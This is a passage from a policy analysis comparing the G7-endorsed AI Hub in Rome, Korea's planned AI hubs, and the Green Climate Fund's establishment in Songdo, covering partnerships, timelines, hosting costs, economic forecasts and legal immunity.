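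The hub has done better on partnerships, though the headline figures need careful reading. The partners announced 25 partnerships at the launch, according to UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025). These ranged from an agreement with the European Commission to assistance with the chatbot. In June 2026 the hub held two days of meetings in Bologna that ended with seven more. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) presents all seven as agreements with European industry leaders, but three of them link a body called IRIS Africa with the Africa Compute Fund and two AI companies, with no European partner named. In another, the company Twist "expressed interest" in supplying refurbished phones and laptops.

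The agreement between DeepLeaf and Fondazione Edmund Mach looks more useful. DeepLeaf, a Moroccan start-up, makes software that detects crop diseases. The foundation, an Italian farm research institute, will check DeepLeaf's models scientifically. Farmers who use an app to decide whether to spray have good reason to want that check, and a small company would struggle to pay for it.

Some of the results in the same release probably owe little to the hub. Chestify AI Labs, whose software helps to read chest X-rays, has screened nearly 50,000 patients, but the figure doesn't separate those screened before it joined the hub. Crane AI Labs ran a Luganda model on Leonardo, which it could hardly have done without the hub. UNDP calls Crane the first African language company to run a model on a European supercomputer. It isn't yet clear whether Luganda speakers use the model.

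All these numbers come from the hub's own partners. There does not seem to be an independent evaluation yet, which is normal for such a young project. Capacci (2025) complained in *Piano Mattei*, a July analysis for an Italian university's public finance observatory, that the government's reports on the Mattei Plan often left out how much money each project got, or mixed public and private funds. The 2026 report gives the hub's budget and sources of computing, but not the numbers that would show whether the hub works, such as how many start-ups found paying customers or were still in business a year later.

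For the hub's next stage, Italy was working in February 2026 on an accelerator for African start-ups, according to iAfrica. The initial €50 million would come from a venture capital fund backed by two Italian investors. If the accelerator goes ahead, that sum would be more than three times the hub's own budget, and the investors would need a return on it. They might therefore prefer a start-up that sells to banks over one with a better product for poor farmers.

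### The visit from South Chungcheong

Park Soo-hyun, the governor of South Chungcheong province, visited the Rome hub on 27 August 2026 during a wider trip to Italy. The province had formally asked to learn how the hub brings companies and public bodies together. According to UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub* (2026), people call the province "the AI capital of Korea".

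The Italian side took the visit seriously. A diplomat, an adviser on the Mattei Plan and three people from UNDP joined the head of the minister's office in receiving Park. DeepLeaf, Terna and the cybersecurity centre Cyber 4.0, which trains African start-ups to protect their systems, presented their work. Two months earlier, Italy and Korea had raised their relations to a "special strategic partnership" with AI at its centre.

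Park told his hosts that most Korean regions had promised to use AI for industry, while his province wanted to balance AI with people's needs. He hoped for a formal partnership, possibly with a memorandum of understanding, but UNDP did not announce one. A memorandum could bring joint projects to South Chungcheong, but not the Global AI Hub, because the Korean government chooses the hub's site.

The province could learn from the Rome hub, which depends little on any one place. UNDP provides the office in Rome, the supercomputer is in Bologna, and the hub has met its start-ups in Nairobi, Turin and Bologna. Although the province has no international airport of its own, it could support a hub in Korea by testing farm software or finding business partners while the UN staff worked elsewhere.

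UNDP also has an overlap to resolve, because it runs the Rome hub and has signed Korea's letter of intent for another one. The African Development Bank has been a partner of the Rome hub since its launch and is also a partner of the planned Korea–Africa hub. A Kenyan start-up could end up with two applications, two sets of mentors and computing time on two incompatible machines. UNDP could avoid some of this duplication by having Korea's hub accept start-ups that have already completed the Rome programme.

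### From the vote on Songdo to the first projects

The UN climate conference created the Green Climate Fund in 2010 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Korea, Germany, Switzerland, Mexico, Namibia and Poland offered to host its permanent headquarters. The Fund's board met in Songdo on 20 October 2012 and voted in rounds, dropping the country with the fewest votes each time. Korea won after five rounds, according to Devex's *South Korea wins Green Climate Fund*. Hwang's *Songdo of Incheon City Wins Bid to Bring in Headquarters* describes a close race between Songdo and Bonn.

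Incheon City's *About the GCF* attributes Korea's successful bid to host the fund to the country's new rules on emissions, its lobbying at the G20 and a UN summit in Rio de Janeiro, and an organising committee under the head of the Korea International Trade Association. Korea had also doubled its target for cutting emissions in 2013, though only to 3% of expected emissions.

The legal work took less than a year. After the vote, the board recorded the choice as a consensus in the Green Climate Fund's *Selection of the host country of the Fund*, and the climate conference in Doha endorsed it. On 15 March 2013 the board reviewed a draft headquarters agreement and authorised its co-chairs to sign the final text, according to the Fund's *Headquarters Agreement* (2013). Korea and the Fund signed it in June, and it came into force in August, according to the Fund's *Headquarters* page. The office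 opened thirteen and a half months after the vote, on 4 December 2013, according to IISD (2013), an institute that reports on environmental talks.

It helped that Korea's bid for the Fund already included a city and a building, so the board knew where the staff would go. By contrast, UN agencies signed their letter for the Global AI Hub before Korea had opened a contest for the site. If the government chooses a site in February 2027 and the remaining steps take as long as they did for the Fund, the hub would open around April 2028, after the government's target of 2027. Korea could still meet the target with a temporary office, like the one in Bonn that the Fund used until it moved to Songdo.

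After its office opened, the Fund still had to raise money and agree on rules for spending it. Its board approved the first eight projects only in November 2015, three years after choosing Songdo. The Rome hub had its first group of start-ups about fifteen months after the G7 summit. UNDP already had rules for contracts and staff, and computing time is much easier to hand out than money for a dam or a solar plant.

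Korea's bank hubs should move at a pace closer to Rome's than to the Fund's because, like Rome's hub, they belong to institutions that already have working procedures. The joint UN hub's pace depends on its legal form. A new programme with its own budget and committee would have to settle many of the same questions that delayed the Fund's first grants.

### What Korea paid

Incheon offered the Fund free office space in a new 33-storey tower, according to Eco-Business' *Incheon makes final push for fund*. The city first called the building I-Tower and later G-Tower. Several UN agencies also work there. The national government pledged $40 million to help the Fund get started.

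Korea has since pledged about $600 million for the Fund's work in three rounds, in 2014, 2019 and 2023. The money pays for projects in developing countries, and governments that don't host the Fund have given far more, so it is not really a cost of hosting. But giving little would embarrass a host, so Korea would perhaps have pledged less if Bonn had won.

The host must pay for the free offices for as long as the Fund stays, and may have to provide more. Incheon later commissioned a feasibility study for a "GCF Complex", with new conference halls and dedicated offices for the Fund and other international organisations. Park reports in *Incheon City Begins Feasibility Study for Songdo 'GCF Complex' Development* that the city aimed to complete it in 2028. Cities promising free space to the Global AI Hub should expect similar requests if it grows.

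### Forecasts of 8,000 staff and $800 billion

Before the vote, The Korea Times (2012) reported that the Fund was expected to bring Songdo 100 trillion won in economic benefits, about $90 billion at the time. Incheon's mayor, Song Young-gil, thought the effect would be a hundred times that of hosting the 2018 Winter Olympics. After the vote, *Songdo to host UN climate fund* (Kim, 2012) gave a lower figure of 380 billion won a year, which would take about 263 years to add up to 100 trillion.

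The table compares the main forecasts with figures for 2026 from Han's *Incheon Emerges as a Global Financial Hub* (2026).

| | Forecast in 2012 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Fund | $800 billion | More than $20 billion in 354 projects |
| Staff in Songdo | 8,000 eventually | About 400 |
| Yearly benefit to Korea | 380 billion won ($344 million) | No comparable figure |

The first row probably explains most of the others. Rich countries had promised developing ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and the $800 billion looks like eight years of that sum. But the promise covered all climate finance, including private investment and other banks' loans, and the Fund was to be only one of its channels. A fund that handled all of it might have needed thousands of staff.

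Moon's *Green Climate Fund, $1.2 Billion Climate Change Response Projects* reports that the Fund had about 250 staff in October 2021 and planned to expand to 300. It now has 400 people in Songdo, from more than 70 countries. This is encouraging for Korea, which worries about persuading foreigners to move. Songdo is about an hour from Seoul, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Our values* page, but the distance has evidently not kept the Fund from hiring abroad. The staff figures don't show how long people stay or how many candidates turned the Fund down, and either would be better evidence of what life in Songdo is like.

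A rough calculation suggests how far the yearly benefit fell short. Suppose each of the 400 staff spends $80,000 a year in Korea. For visitors, the Asia Business Daily counted more than 1,500 foreigners who came to Incheon for climate meetings in the second half of 2022. Suppose 3,000 now come each year and spend $2,000 each:

400 × $80,000 = $32 million

3,000 × $2,000 = $6 million

$38 million ÷ $344 million ≈ 11%

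The spending figures are guesses, and the sum leaves out what the Fund pays local suppliers. Doubling the total would still give less than a quarter of the forecast. That would be a decent return only when compared with the free office space provided, rather than with the forecast.

Officials also hoped that the Fund would attract other institutions. Hwang reported that Songdo now had a much better chance of winning the World Bank's Korean office, which opened there in 2013. After that, growth was slow. Songdo had ten international organisations shortly before the vote and 15 in July 2026. The Fund and the World Bank account for two of the five added, so the net gain from other institutions was three in nearly fourteen years. This gives some reason to doubt the snowball effect that Goyang's mayor expects from the Global AI Hub.

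### Immunity in Korea and elsewhere

The headquarters agreement was meant to let the Fund's officials work independently in Korea, according to the Green Climate Fund. The agreement also gave the Fund and its staff privileges and immunities, a Korean official said in Eco-Business' *Korea signs deal to host new UN Green Climate Fund*.

But a host can grant immunity only on its own territory. The Green Climate Fund has close ties to the UN climate treaty but is not a UN agency, so the UN's conventions on immunity do not automatically protect it. In 2015 it adopted a standard text, *Draft provisions for privileges and immunities*, for negotiating immunity agreements with individual countries. Without an agreement, its staff could be sued over a failed project in the country where it took place.

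Most of the agencies behind the Global AI Hub can secure immunity more easily, because Korea and most countries where they work joined the main UN conventions on immunity decades ago. The hub would lose this advantage if the partners turned it into a new organisation, or if a Korean foundation employed its engineers. A lawsuit over data leaked from a refugee camp could then end up in a local court, and it would be unclear who was immune.

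The Fund's independence comes from its board and funding as well as its legal status. Its 24 board members, half of them from developing countries, decide which projects get money, and Korea supplies only a small part of that money. If a Korean minister wanted the Fund to favour Korean solar panels, the other members could refuse. The Rome hub has no comparable protection, because one Italian ministry, whose job is to promote Italian business, pays for it and helps to lead it. The hub has still done useful work, but UNDP would find it hard to overrule the hub's only large funder.

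### An institution and a branch office

Korea's AI hubs will mostly resemble the Rome hub in this respect. The Fund is a poor guide to them because it is a whole institution. Its director works in Songdo, its board can hire more staff when it has more work, and donors around the world pay the salaries. The bank hubs will be small units whose managers report to Washington, Manila or Abidjan, and the Global AI Hub's staff will belong to agencies based mainly in Europe and New York.

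The source of the funding affects the local benefit more than the cities seem to expect. When the Fund pays an analyst in Songdo, most of the money comes from outside Korea. If the science ministry pays for 40 UN staff, their spending on rent and restaurants only returns part of the Korean tax money that funds them, because they save some or send it home. The host city still gains, at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere in the country. For Korea as a whole, the hub is worth its cost only if it brings better aid, influence or business for Korean companies, and counting staff and visitors won't measure any of these.

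It also affects how permanent the offices are. The Green Climate Fund can put some of its work elsewhere, and a model agreement it drafted in 2025 provides for regional offices outside Korea. But to move the headquarters, its board would have to reopen the 2012 contest to host the Fund and negotiate with a new host. The ADB, by contrast, could close its AI centre in an ordinary reorganisation once the trust fund ran out, and send the staff back to Manila.
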